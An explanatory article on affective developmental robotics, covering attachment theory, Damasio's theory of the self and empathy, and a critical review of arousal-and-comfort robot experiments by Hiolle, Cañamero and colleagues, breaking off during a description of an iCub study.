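# Affective developmental robotics: attachment, empathy and the development of a self in robots

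## What ideas about infants and the self do these robots build on?

Researchers in affective developmental robotics study emotional development by building robots that acquire emotional and social abilities through their bodies and their interactions with people. They draw on attachment theory, which concerns the bond between infants and their caregivers, and on theories that trace the self to the regulation of the body. Some propose that a robot could develop a sense of self and empathy much as a child does.

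In one of the field's basic experiments, a robot explores a set of unfamiliar objects and tries to learn their features. If the features are familiar, it moves on to other objects. If they are somewhat new, it stays with them. If there are too many new features for its learning to keep up with, an internal number called arousal rises and stays high, and the robot starts to look for a person. Arousal falls when someone comes into view or strokes the robot, which then returns to the objects. If nobody responds, arousal falls more slowly. *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a robot of this kind and calls the person its caregiver, a word the field uses for anyone who responds to the robot's signals, or any program standing in for such a person.

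Hiolle and colleagues were studying regulation and learning, and nothing in the scene requires a self. It interests theorists of the self because it includes an internal state that can go wrong, an object that disturbs it, and somebody else who puts it right. In *The feeling of what happens* (1999), the neurologist Antonio Damasio traced the human self to a regulated body and the changes that objects cause in it. In *Towards Artificial Empathy*, the paper that proposed affective developmental robotics under that name, Asada (2014) expects the distinction between self and others to grow out of exchanges with caregivers. Whether these elements are enough for a self depends largely on how the theories define their terms.

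### Building a robot to study a child

Developmental roboticists try to get a robot to acquire an ability over time instead of programming the finished ability. The affective branch grew out of cognitive developmental robotics, which was already an established programme when *Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (Asada, Hosoda and colleagues, 2009) surveyed it. The programme's central idea is physical embodiment. An agent's limbs, muscles and senses limit what it can do to its surroundings, and these limits structure the signals it learns from. Later in development, other people supply structure too. A caregiver helps with an action at first and then helps less, which psychologists call scaffolding.

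Researchers take a hypothesis from neuroscience or developmental psychology and write it as a computational model. They simulate whatever a real robot cannot do, such as grow. Then they test the hypothesis on humans, animals or real robots, revise it, and start again. Robots also help psychologists, since a robot that behaves identically every time makes a useful partner in an experiment.

Asada and colleagues present a simulated fetus by Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Shinji Sangawa as an early success of the cycle. The body had 19 segments with muscles and floated in liquid inside an elastic wall. Its nervous system consisted of a spine, a medulla and simple sensory and motor areas of cortex. Kuniyoshi and Sangawa gave each muscle a stretch reflex and an oscillator but built in no circuit to coordinate one muscle with another. Coordinated movements of the whole body still appeared, and a newborn version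 of the model rolled over and made something like crawling motions. Such movements can therefore arise without an inborn plan, but a simulation cannot show whether they arise that way in a human fetus. The last step of the cycle calls for the same caution because its "real agents" include robots. A hypothesis that works on a robot has passed an engineering test, but only data from children can show that children develop in that way.

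Asada applied this method to emotion. He objected that designers of earlier "empathic" robots had specified how the machine should show empathy in each situation, so the ability did not extend to new ones. He proposed that robots should learn empathic behaviour through social interaction, with the aims of understanding how human affect develops and designing humanoids that can live alongside people. A robot might learn to comfort people very well through a process unlike infant development, which would serve the second aim but not the first.

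### Attachment and the pull of novelty

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist. He used "attachment" to mean a child's tie to a particular figure, whom the child seeks for comfort under threat and uses as a base for exploring. *Attachment and loss* (Bowlby, 1969) argued that this tie does not depend on feeding, although the common view then was that infants come to love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Bowlby drew on evidence from animals. Konrad Lorenz had shown that newly hatched goslings follow the first moving thing they see, even a cardboard box, and come to prefer it although it gives them no food. Guinea pigs isolated within hours of birth would approach and follow a flat piece of white wood. If Bowlby was right, the need for comfort is separate from the need for food, and a robot modelled on an infant should have one variable for comfort and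 another for energy.

An attachment figure supports an infant's exploration as a secure base and gives comfort in distress as a safe haven. Bowlby reports observations by the psychologist Mary Ainsworth in Uganda that show both functions. Soon after infants could crawl, they made short excursions away from the mother, sometimes out of her sight, and came back from time to time as if to check on her. If something frightened or hurt the child, or if the mother moved off, the child stopped exploring at once and hurried back or cried. The youngest infant Ainsworth saw do this was twenty-eight weeks old.

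Bowlby explained the pattern by a control system of the kind engineers build, such as a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a set value and runs the heating until the two agree. The child's system has a set goal, a degree of closeness to the attachment figure, and adjusts the child's behaviour until the goal is reached. Tiredness, pain, hunger, an alarming event or the mother's departure switches it on. The more strongly it is running, the more closeness it takes to switch it off. A mildly uneasy child may need only to see or hear the mother, while a badly frightened one needs to be held. Very young infants bring the mother nearer by crying and smiling, but they do not yet adjust these signals to where she is. This kind of control becomes evident after about eight months, and especially after the first birthday.

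Hiolle and colleagues kept Bowlby's control loop, but their robot regulates its arousal rather than its distance from the caregiver. Closeness matters only because seeing a face or being touched lowers the robot's arousal. This change has some support from physiology. By their account, a caregiver's comfort prompts the infant's body to release opioids, which calm the infant and can reduce the stress hormone cortisol. Psychologists use the term co-regulation when one individual's internal state is regulated through interaction with another.

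Ainsworth turned the theory into a laboratory test called the Strange Situation. An infant of about a year plays in an unfamiliar room, meets a stranger, and goes through brief separations from the mother and reunions with her. *Infant–Mother Attachment* (Ainsworth, 1979) describes the main patterns of response, which are easiest to tell apart at the reunions. Securely attached infants explore while the mother is there, explore less when she has gone, and seek contact or interaction when she returns. Ambivalent infants show some anxiety even before she leaves, are intensely distressed by the separation, and both seek and resist contact when she returns. Avoidant infants rarely cry at the separation and avoid or ignore her when she returns.

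Ainsworth had also watched the same families at home through the first year. Mothers of the secure infants had responded more sensitively to their signals during feeding, crying and play. She concluded that an infant gradually forms a "working model" of the mother as someone who will or will not respond, and that security lies in that expectation. It is less certain what caused this correlation. Ainsworth thought there was a strong case that the mothers' behaviour made the difference in her sample, but she cited two studies suggesting that ambivalent infants may have been difficult from birth. Robots appeal to psychologists here because an experimenter can hold the "infant" constant and vary only the caregiver. Hiolle and colleagues add that the best style of care depends on the infant and the culture.

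Ainsworth cites the psychologist Rudolph Schaffer's view that an infant is attached to someone only if the infant does not treat that person as interchangeable with others. By this criterion, a robot whose arousal falls at the sight of any face has a mechanism for taking comfort but no attachment.

Attachment researchers mostly studied strangers and separations, but the robot in the opening scene faces something milder, too many things to learn. For this, Hiolle and colleagues drew on the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity. Berlyne held that exploration is influenced mainly by properties such as novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity, which he called collative because they depend on comparing what is perceived with what was expected. A mismatch causes conflicting responses and raises arousal, and the animal keeps engaging with the object until the conflict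 is resolved and arousal falls. When arousal is low, the animal looks for something new, so exploration keeps arousal at a moderate level.

The core theory behind the arousal and comfort robots combines Berlyne's and Bowlby's accounts. Berlyne's, as the roboticists adopted it, explains why novelty attracts an infant, and Bowlby's explains why novelty can send the infant back to its mother. The combined theory puts both on a single scale of arousal, so that a little novelty leads the infant to explore and too much leads it to return. This is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out the infant's expectations about one particular person, which Ainsworth thought central.

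### Damasio's three layers

Damasio came to study the self because he could explain fairly well how the brain triggers an emotion and maps the resulting changes in the body, but not how the organism comes to know that the feeling is its own. His solution in *The feeling of what happens* has three layers, and his example of a pedestrian and an oncoming car can illustrate all three.

A woman is crossing a street when a car comes at her fast. Her eyes and neck turn towards it, and her heart, gut and skin react. Her brain was already mapping the state of her body before the car appeared. It does this all the time, because the body survives only within narrow limits of temperature, blood chemistry and so on, and keeping it within them, which is called homeostasis, requires information about its current state. This moment-to-moment mapping is the protoself, and the car changes it. In the 1999 version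 of Damasio's theory, nobody is conscious of the protoself, and it has no perception or knowledge of its own. Damasio calls it a reference point.

For the woman to know that a car is bearing down on her, her brain must do more. It has one set of maps for her body and another for the car, and the car's maps are causing changes in the body's. Damasio proposes that further structures take in signals from both and represent the whole sequence: the body as it was, the arrival of the car, and the body as the car has changed it. This second-order map, as he calls it, makes the image of the car stand out from everything else in the street. Because it is partly a map of the body, it takes the form of a feeling, roughly that this is happening to me. That momentary feeling is the core self. It comes in pulses, one for each object that engages the organism, and objects follow one another so quickly that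 it seems continuous.

Damasio stresses that bodily reactions alone would not be enough. A creature with a protoself and a car in view, but no second-order map, would react and might well jump out of the way without knowing anything about it.

His example can be extended. Safe on the pavement, the woman remembers that a cyclist knocked her down on this same street, thinks of her children, and resolves to use the crossing from now on. Such memories and plans, all attributed to the same individual, make up the autobiographical self. It depends on the core self, because each returning memory acts as a new object and has to produce its own pulse of core self before the woman can be conscious of it.

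Damasio's evidence came largely from neurological patients. One man stopped in mid-sentence during a seizure, drank from a coffee cup and walked to the door without answering to his name. Damasio took this to show that wakefulness and some attention can continue while the sense of self is suspended. A patient in such a seizure still has her personal memories but cannot reach them until consciousness returns. Another patient, Emily, had damage to the visual areas of her brain and could not recognise her own face in a mirror. She worked out that it had to be hers because she was the one standing there. She was otherwise fully conscious, and was aware that she did not recognise the face. Her case is relevant to robots that pass a mirror test, because someone can evidently have a core self and still fail one.

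Cases like these support the claim that the autobiographical self depends on the core self. A person who loses the core self also loses the autobiographical self, but a person may lose a whole category of knowledge and keep the core self. These cases do not show the order in which a child acquires the layers.

Damasio's later wording has encouraged people to treat the two questions as one. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), excerpted for a university course in Tougaw's *The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind* (2013), he wrote that the self "is built in stages". The stages in that passage are operations that separate but coordinated regions carry out in a brain that is awake now, not ages in a child's development. Damasio had said very little about children in 1999. He expected early life to contain little more than repeated states of core self, with the autobiographical self growing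 as memories accumulate. That guess implies that an infant has a protoself and a core self from early on, and that the mechanism of the core self hardly changes afterwards. Reading the three layers as successive steps in the growth of a child or a robot is a further claim that needs evidence from infants.

In 1999 an engineer could have hoped to supply a protoself by giving a machine a continuous record of its own condition. The 2010 book also made this task much harder, because in it the protoself produces "primordial feelings", a wordless sense that one's living body exists. Damasio has since gone further. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a discussion of his views, quotes him as holding that tissues outside the nervous system contribute to every conscious moment, so theories based on the brain alone will probably fail.

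Krauss and Maier (2020), in *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?*, read Damasio as demanding less of a machine. They take his model to be a mechanism that a programmer could, at least in theory, implement completely. That is plausible for the architecture of maps and second-order maps, but hard to reconcile with his later emphasis on living tissue, unless a program can substitute for the tissue too. Damasio himself has not dismissed machines. His university profile, USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026), lists "a new generation of vulnerable robots" among the subjects of his recent work, next to the biology of consciousness.

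### Other selves, and other people's feelings

Roboticists often use a more modest vocabulary taken from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Asada uses the term "ecological self" for the self an agent has through physical interaction with its surroundings. An infant banging a toy on a table, for example, learns how its own movement relates to the noise and the jolt. The idea owes much to James Gibson's psychology of perception, in which the senses are tuned to regularities in the environment and pick them up directly. A caregiver may be helping, but the infant does not yet represent the caregiver as another person. The interpersonal self is the self an infant has in exchanges where it does represent the caregiver this way, such as taking turns passing a ball.

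These ideas appeal to engineers because timing, turn-taking and the match between a movement and its effects can all be measured in a robot without deciding whether it feels anything. Asada has arranged these selves, with a later "social self", into a developmental sequence for robots. But they do not correspond to Damasio's layers. The ecological self concerns the body's place among things outside it, while the protoself rests on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. A robot could therefore have much of an ecological self and no protoself.

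Neisser's terms do capture the self–other distinction, the ability to tell one's own body, actions or feelings from someone else's. This distinction separates the kinds of empathy. Emotional contagion does not require it. Asada gives the example of a mouse that watches another mouse receive an electric shock while a tone sounds. Later the first mouse freezes at the tone, though it has never had a shock. It has taken on the other mouse's state without representing whose state it was or what caused it.

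Affective empathy, which Asada calls emotional empathy, means sharing another's feeling while knowing that the feeling is the other's. Someone who winces at a friend's burnt hand and reaches for it has affective empathy, whereas a baby who cries because another baby is crying probably has only contagion. Cognitive empathy means knowing or inferring another's state without necessarily sharing it, as when a doctor recognises a patient's fear but remains calm. It requires taking the other's perspective and overlaps with theory of mind. Some simulation studies apply "affective empathy" more loosely, to agents whose internal states a designer has coupled. By the stricter definition, such agents may have only contagion.

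Asada arranges these terms in ascending order, from contagion through the two kinds of empathy to sympathy and compassion, and finally to envy and schadenfreude, in which one person's feeling is the opposite of another's. He bases this on the work of the primatologist Frans de Waal, who nests the more complex forms around contagion like the shells of a Russian doll. De Waal's model describes evolution, but Asada also applies it to child development, on the stated condition that "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny", meaning that the growth of an individual repeats the history of its species. Biologists abandoned that as a general law long ago, so the order in which children acquire these abilities has to be established by studying children.

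## How does a robot use a caregiver's comfort while it explores?

Engineers had built most of the parts of a robot that seeks comfort while it explores before Hiolle and colleagues combined them in 2014. Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a sociable robot of the late 1990s, had separate drives for object play, face-to-face contact and rest. Each could be too high, too low or within a satisfactory range. Kismet's arousal followed the state of these drives and helped to select its facial expression, so a person who overstimulated the robot saw an angry face and knew to stop. In a doctoral thesis on the later robots, *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hiolle (2015) writes that they differ from Kismet mainly in having an explicit variable for the comfort that a person gives.

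In 2000 Likhachev and Arkin, in *Robotic Comfort Zones*, modelled Bowlby's attachment figure as the source of a force that pulls a wandering robot back. The strength of the pull is the product of four numbers: a fixed maximum, the quality of the bond, a term that grows as the robot's comfort falls, and a term for distance. The distance term is zero in a "safe zone" close to the attachment object, rises steadily across a wider "comfort zone" and stays at its maximum beyond that. They tested this on a real robot in a room with chairs for obstacles, a potted tree for the attachment object and a comfort zone of three metres. In five minutes, the robot got as far as some tables beyond the chairs at the highest comfort level, but never reached the chairs at the lowest. They fixed the comfort level before each run, so nothing that happened to the robot, near the tree or away from it, could change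 it.

Arnaud Blanchard and Lola Cañamero came closer to a two-way relation with robots modelled on Lorenz's goslings. Each robot stored the sight of the object it had imprinted on as a "desired perception" and moved to get that sight back. Later versions learned several desired perceptions and linked them to the comfort a person had given. These robots explored when they had recently received plenty of comfort, and retreated to the nearest familiar sight when it ran out.

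In 2008 Hiolle and Cañamero added learning. They put AIBO, Sony's robot dog, among toys and let it learn what its sensors picked up, with the experimenter as its caregiver. A responsive experimenter strongly influenced the robot, because quick comfort moved it away from the places with the most novelty. Neither constant attention nor complete neglect seemed ideal. By the end of every run the robot had learned all the patterns it had met, and it kept turning in search of something new. The 2014 study grew out of the question of how much care suits which robot.

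### From a picture of toys to a level of arousal

The 2014 study used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which stood at a table with toy cubes and balls on a black cloth. It could take up to six steps sideways, which gave it seven views of the table, and then it stepped back toward its starting point. It repeated a cycle of seeing, learning and choosing an action about every 0.3 seconds.

Software first picks out the three largest closed outlines in the camera image. It measures seven values for an outline, covering its area, perimeter, position and average colour, and sorts each value into one of fifty bins. This produces a pattern of 350 ones and zeros, and the robot learns only these patterns. It can learn that something red of a certain size appears on the left, but it never touches the objects or finds out what they do. Because the pattern includes position, a familiar ball looks partly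 new after the robot steps sideways.

The pattern goes to two neural networks. One is a Hopfield network, a memory that responds to an input by settling on the closest pattern it has stored. The difference between the recalled pattern and the one in view is the recall error, Err. The other is a self-organising map, which sorts patterns into categories. The unit on the map that best matches the input shifts its connection weights towards it, and Sur is the total shift across the map. Both numbers are high for a new scene and fall as the scene becomes familiar. Their average is the stimulation:

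Stim(t) = [Err(t) + Sur(t)] / 2

The published formula adds up raw differences, so anyone rebuilding the robot would have to choose a scale that makes the result comparable with the arousal thresholds.

Arousal follows one of two rules. If comfort is at or below 0.1, arousal is a running average of stimulation:

Ar(t) = [5 × Ar(t−1) + Stim(t)] / 6

The newest value counts for only a sixth, so a single odd image hardly matters, while a run of novel ones pushes arousal up. If comfort is above 0.1, the second rule applies:

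Ar(t) = Ar(t−1) − 0.6 × Comf(t)

This rule leaves out stimulation, so while comfort stays above 0.1, nothing the robot sees can raise its arousal, however new it is. Comfort therefore lowers arousal and temporarily keeps novelty from raising it again.

Comfort itself comes from a face in view or a touch on the sensors on the robot's head. While either signal is present, comfort builds up as another running average:

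Comf(t) = [τ × Comf(t−1) + touch + face] / (τ + 1)

When both are gone, it fades by a constant proportion at each step:

Comf(t) = β × Comf(t−1)

The number β is the share of comfort that survives from one step to the next.

Arousal alone then determines the action. Below 0.4, the robot steps sideways to a new view. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays where it is and keeps looking at the same objects. At 0.6 or above, it stops exploring and moves its head to search for a face, which it follows if it finds one. Both networks keep learning at every step, whatever the level of arousal, so in the published equations arousal affects learning only through what is in front of the camera and for how long.

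### How long comfort lasts

Hiolle and colleagues compared a "needy" version of this robot (β = 0.7, τ = 3) with an "independent" version (β = 0.95, τ = 8) that was otherwise identical. The names describe how often each robot looks for a person, and they are relative. In an AIBO version that museum visitors had tried earlier, a β of 0.95 was the needy setting, though that robot updated its comfort ten times a second. β matters more than τ, which Hiolle later removed from the model because it had very little influence.

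β controls how quickly comfort fades after the person leaves. If comfort is at 1 when the person leaves, the needy robot's comfort falls to 0.7 after one step, 0.49 after two, and below 0.1 after seven, which takes about two seconds. The independent robot's comfort takes 45 steps, or between 13 and 14 seconds, to fall below 0.1.

Suppose comfort has brought arousal down to zero and everything in view is completely new, so that stimulation is 1 at every step. Once comfort no longer blocks it, arousal climbs to 0.17, 0.31, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.598, then passes the upper threshold at the sixth step. The needy robot would look for a person again about four seconds after the last touch, and the independent robot after about fifteen. Real stimulation would fall as the networks learned, so these are the shortest likely intervals.

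The strength of comfort also affects whether the robot stays with an object or moves on. A comfort level of 1 lowers arousal by 0.6 in one step, which is the whole distance from the upper threshold to zero. The robot then skips the middle range, in which it would stay and learn, and moves on to the next view. Weaker comfort can leave arousal in the middle range, and the robot turns back to the object that had raised its arousal. Hiolle and colleagues suggest that a person could give a little comfort to keep the robot at an object worth learning and more comfort to send it elsewhere.

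### Two robots at two tables

A program simulated the caregiver in the first two experiments. One second after the robot began to look for a person, the program changed the touch and face variables as if someone had responded. Using a program kept the care identical for both robots, which a human caregiver could not have done, but it also meant that the experiments tested only the robot's side of the relationship.

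The first table had only a few objects on it, and both robots reached the far end after about 50 seconds and were back after about 83. The needy robot called for comfort much more often on the way. The independent robot's comfort took up to ten seconds to fade, and it tended to keep moving during that time. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the two robots need different styles of caregiving to achieve the same result, but the program followed the same rule with both. The robots called for different amounts of care, which follows directly from β.

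The robots behaved differently at the second table, which was crowded. The independent robot went along the table twice in 140 seconds and called no more often than at the first table. The needy robot took 170 seconds, called more often than it had at the first table, and spent longer in the middle range of arousal.

Hiolle and colleagues say that the independent robot explored more while the needy robot learned more. They infer that the needy robot learned more because it spent longer in front of novel objects and its arousal fell from high to medium while it stood there, which they take as a sign that the networks were learning the patterns. They did not test what either robot had retained, for instance by showing it the same objects again and comparing the recall errors. In the thesis, Hiolle writes more carefully that the needy robot "spent more time trying to learn".

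Hiolle measured the accuracy of learning in some runs with AIBO, which makes the inference more plausible. The experimenter acted as a caregiver of high, medium or low responsiveness for five minutes each. The measure was the mismatch between the pattern in view and the best-matching unit on the map, so a lower value means more accurate learning.

| Caregiver's responsiveness | Time exploring | Time attending | Time searching for a person | Different patterns met | Mismatch |
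|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 39% | 16% | 771 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 22% | 58% | 21% | 541 | 0.029 |
| Low | 11% | 45% | 39% | 374 | 0.064 |

The robot's map fitted better the more time it spent attending to what was in front of it. A very responsive caregiver made it move on before it had learned much about any one scene, while a very unresponsive one left it turning its head in search of a face, which kept changing what it saw. This is the best evidence from these robots that a moderate amount of care can help learning most, but Hiolle reports only one run for each style, and the three runs differed in how many patterns there were to learn.

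The Nao results have a similar weakness. Hiolle and colleagues ran each robot ten times at each table, 40 runs in all, but they show only one representative run for each combination and say the others were very similar. They give no averages or measure of spread, so readers cannot tell how the 30-second difference compares with the ordinary variation between runs.

It is also uncertain why the crowded table was hard for the robot. Hiolle looked at images from moments when arousal was high and the robot called for help, and found that in some of them the software had drawn the outlines wrongly. For example, it had merged two neighbouring objects into one, or traced only the top of a cube because the light fell unevenly. Mergers happen when objects stand close together, which must be more common on a crowded table. Some of the needy robot's extra distress calls may therefore reflect errors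 in its vision software more than the complexity of the scene. A caregiver could not have told the difference, since the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

Hiolle also describes a test in which the experimenter replaced all the objects halfway through a run. Both robots called for comfort more often after the change, the needy one more than the independent one. Because the rise followed a known change in the surroundings, it supports the claim that the system responds to novelty. Again, there was one run for each robot.

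### Responsive care makes the robot needier

In the third experiment the robot adjusted its own profile. Hiolle and colleagues gave it a running estimate, Resp, of how responsive its caregiver was. The estimate started at 0.5 and changed only while the robot was looking for a person. At each such step it went up if comfort was above 0.1 and down if it was not:

Resp(t) = Resp(t−1) ± 0.03 × [1 − Resp(t−1)]

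The estimate then set how long comfort would last:

β = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − Resp)

A similar formula set τ. β falls to 0.7, the needy setting, when the caregiver is perfectly responsive, but it rises when the caregiver is less responsive, and the effect of each comforting response then lasts longer.

The experimenter took over as caregiver for five runs at the crowded table, alternating between answering every call and answering few or none. In the run that Hiolle and colleagues present as typical, the experimenter answered every call for about the first 150 seconds, and the robot gradually became needier. After the experimenter stopped answering, the robot looked for a person without success at about 170 and 240 seconds, and its estimate fell. When the robot finally received comfort at about 320 seconds, the effect lasted noticeably longer than before, and the robot went off to explore.

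The mechanism worked as its designers intended, at least in that run, but the formula they printed would work less smoothly. Each step with comfort shrinks the gap between the estimate and 1 by 3 per cent, and each step without comfort widens it by 3 per cent. If the estimate has reached 0.95, the gap is 0.05. Seven seconds of fruitless searching, or 24 steps, would only double the gap, so the estimate would fall to 0.90. After a long history of good care, the robot's estimate would therefore barely change when its caregiver left.

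The same seven seconds push the estimate from its starting value of 0.5 to just below zero, because the formula has no lower limit. When the estimate is zero, β is 1 and comfort never fades. Below zero, β is greater than 1 and comfort grows even with nobody present. After one more touch, a robot with a negative estimate would never look for a person again. Hiolle and colleagues state that the estimate lies between 0 and 1, so their program presumably had a limit that the formula leaves out. Hiolle repeats the formula in the thesis but uses a better one for a later robot. In the later formula, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 when comfort comes and towards 0.1 when it does not, so it cannot get stuck at either end of its range or go beyond it.

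The rule is puzzling because it makes the robot call more when it receives good care. Studies of infants mostly suggest otherwise. Silvia Bell and Ainsworth, in *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness* (1972), followed 26 infants through their first year and found that those whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less. They thought that by the end of the year, differences in crying reflected how the mothers had responded rather than the infants' initial irritability. Hiolle and colleagues cite this paper to explain what they mean by responsiveness, but their robot does the opposite.

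The human evidence is mixed. When Hubbard and van IJzendoorn repeated the study in 1991 with a larger group, they found that infants whose mothers had more often ignored their crying in the early weeks cried less often in the weeks that followed, which is closer to the robot's behaviour. Neither study assigned mothers to respond or not to respond, so the cause of the association is unclear in both.

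How often infants call is a different matter from how secure they are. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn examined security in *Sensitivity and Attachment* (1997), a meta-analysis of 66 studies. In the 21 studies closest to Ainsworth's own methods, which covered 1,099 mother-infant pairs, the correlation between the mother's sensitivity and the infant's security was 0.24. Sensitivity therefore matters, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in infants' security. In the robot, by contrast, a single estimate of the caregiver's behaviour sets the whole profile.

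The neglected robot resembles an avoidant infant only outwardly, in that both make few demands. The robot does so because every touch soothes it for longer, and it is hard to see why neglect would have that effect on a child. The rule makes better sense as engineering, because Hiolle and colleagues wanted a robot that adapts to the person it lives with. They treat an answered call as a sign that the person is willing to help and an ignored one as a sign that the person would prefer to be left alone. The robot therefore calls more often on willing people and less often on busy ones, which is considerate whether or not infants develop that way.

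### A robot that needs to eat

Another argument for the rule is that asking for help early is useful if help usually comes. Hiolle tested this with a Nao "toddler" that Matthew Lewis and Cañamero had designed as a companion for children with diabetes. The toddler had to find plastic food, and its need for food grew as it digested what it had eaten. Arousal in this version came from unmet needs instead of novelty. High arousal made the robot's need for company grow, and when that need became stronger than hunger, the robot stopped looking for food and looked for a person. Comfort reduced both arousal and the need for company.

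The robot's estimate of its caregiver determined how fast the need for company grew. At the highest setting the robot turned to a person after about 10 seconds of high arousal, and at the lowest after about 50. Hiolle set 50 seconds as the longest wait because the robot took about that long on average to find food by itself.

The robot roamed an arena three metres square, with food taped to the walls in opposite corners. The experimenter either stayed beside it and responded within 30 seconds, or sat at a desk and took up to two minutes to respond. In both cases the experimenter comforted the robot and then gave it food. Hiolle fixed the robot's expectations at either extreme and made ten runs of ten minutes for each combination of expectations and caregiving. The numbers below are the average food deficit, out of a maximum of 80.

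| Caregiver | Robot set to expect quick help | Robot set to expect slow help |
|---|---|---|
| Responds within 30 seconds | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Takes up to two minutes | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Quick help left the robot less hungry whatever its setting, which Hiolle calls obvious, since the helper fed it. The more informative comparison, along each row, shows that with either caregiver the robot did better when its expectation was right, by 10 points with one and 6 with the other. Both differences are larger than the typical spread between runs. A robot that wrongly expected quick help spent one and a half times as long looking for the person as for food. When its low expectation was correct, it spent less than half as long on the person as on food. This is the clearest result in the series, because the outcome is something the robot needs and each figure comes from ten runs.

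In a fifth set of runs, Hiolle tested whether a robot should adjust its expectations as it goes along. The experimenter alternated between quick and slow help while the robot updated its estimate. The average food deficit was 59.5, and Hiolle judged the adaptation beneficial. The results do not yet show this, because a proper comparison would need runs in which robots with fixed expectations faced the same changing caregiver. Averaging each column of the table gives a rough substitute, with a deficit of 57.4 for a robot that always expected quick help and 59.4 for one that always expected slow help. By this reckoning, adaptation gained nothing. The estimate may have changed too slowly to keep up with the experimenter, or the periods of slow help may have been longer than the periods of quick help.

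If the toddler found food by itself after a long, unanswered search for a person, its arousal fell but its need for company did not, so it kept looking for someone even though it was no longer hungry. The search continued because the variable for that need had not yet decayed. This explains the behaviour without the purpose Hiolle suggests, which is that such a robot might be checking, now that it is safe, whether its caregiver responds. Still, separating distress from the need for company produced behaviour that the earlier Naos, with a single arousal variable, could not show.

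### Hormones and early surroundings

All these robots adapt within minutes, and these changes can reverse just as quickly. Early care is thought to have more lasting effects on children, and another line of work in Cañamero's group addresses this with simulated hormones. It began with a simulated newborn in 1997, whose needs and emotions drove its actions through hormones such as dopamine and epinephrine. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* (2024) builds on that model's simple equations but points out that its dopamine had no influence on motivated behaviour, so the newborn could neither learn from rewards nor anticipate them.

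From 2013, John Lones, Lewis and Cañamero developed what they called epigenetic robots. In animals, long exposure to a hormone can change the number of receptors for it, and so change how strongly the same amount of hormone acts later. The robots had a simplified version of this mechanism, so early conditions altered their later sensitivity. In *From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development* (2016), they let a robot develop from the same initial design in an ordinary environment, in one with many novel things and in one with very little to interact with, then gave it tests adapted from infant psychology. The different environments led to different abilities. The study concerned the variety of a robot's experience more than the responsiveness of a caregiver, so it does not establish whether early care would have a similar effect.

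In *Modelling the Social Buffering Hypothesis in an Artificial Life Environment* (2020), Imran Khan, Lewis and Cañamero studied comfort again, this time by simulating a small society in which contact with a bonded partner reduced an agent's stress. This helped agents with bonds to survive, and often helped the rest of the group too, but how much it helped depended on how harsh the environment was and which agents were bonded to each other.

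## Do people and infant-like robots form attachments?

A person might become attached to a robot, and a robot might have something like an attachment to a person. Researchers often conflate these possibilities because the evidence for both comes from the same interaction, in which a robot calls and a person strokes it. In Bowlby's theory, the child is attached to the parent, and the parent's side of the relationship is caregiving. Someone who comforts a robot is in the parent's position, so a strong wish to comfort it would be a sign of a caregiving bond. To be attached to the robot in Bowlby's sense, the person would have to turn to it when frightened or upset.

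### Museum visitors and a robot dog

In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012) asked whether untrained adults would care for a robot, a role experimenters had mostly played themselves until then. The question mattered in practice because constant care improved the robot's recall. In ten runs the experimenter answered every call from an AIBO, and in ten others the experimenter stroked it a few times at the start and then left it alone. The mismatch between what the robot saw and what its memory recalled averaged 0.35 with constant care and 0.65 without it.

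Over three days at the London Science Museum, 21 adults aged 19 to 60 sat on a play mat with the robot and some toys. Each spent three minutes with a needy version of the robot and three with an independent one, whose arousal rose more slowly and whose comfort lasted longer. Half started with the needy version, and none of them knew how the two differed. They rated the robot on five-point scales after each session.

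| Measure | Needy robot | Independent robot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 | Yes |
| Ease of interacting | 3.45 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 | Yes |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 | Borderline |
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 | Yes |
| Predictability | 2.93 | 2.47 | No |
| Touch recorded by the robot | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |

The visitors clearly preferred the needy robot. They may have enjoyed being needed, but the ratings also fit the simpler explanation that the needy robot reacted more. Once calm, the independent robot kept turning right in search of something new, which turned it away from the person trying to play with it. The gap between the robots in visitors' willingness to assist was only about half as large as the gap in enjoyment. Hiolle and colleagues propose using a robot that moves at random as a control, which would help show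 whether people respond to the arousal-driven behaviour or just to activity.

The claim in the paper's abstract that people cared more for the needy robot is also doubtful. The touch sensors recorded no reliable difference. A coder who did not know the hypotheses scored 100 seconds of each video and found fewer negative gestures towards the needy robot, but the difference in affectionate gestures was not significant. The negative gestures included picking the robot up and moving it back when it turned away, and the independent robot's settings gave people more occasion to do this.

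The experimenters had also told the visitors that this was a baby robot learning with its caregiver's help, and that stroking it or showing it a face would calm it. People who volunteer at a robot exhibition and receive those instructions will probably help. An earlier conference paper, *Assessing human reactions to different robot attachment profiles* (2009), called the robot's two settings "attachment profiles", but they only control how fast its arousal and comfort change. The experiment is evidence that a robot's timing affects how much strangers enjoy looking after it for three minutes.

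### Answering a robot that calls

In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020) gave people longer with a robot and a reason to ignore it. They sat iCub, a humanoid that looks like a child, at a table with a box of toys. The robot's comfort level rose when it detected a face or a touch and fell when it was alone. If the level fell too low, the robot called for attention, and if it rose too high, the robot leaned away and looked down at its toys.

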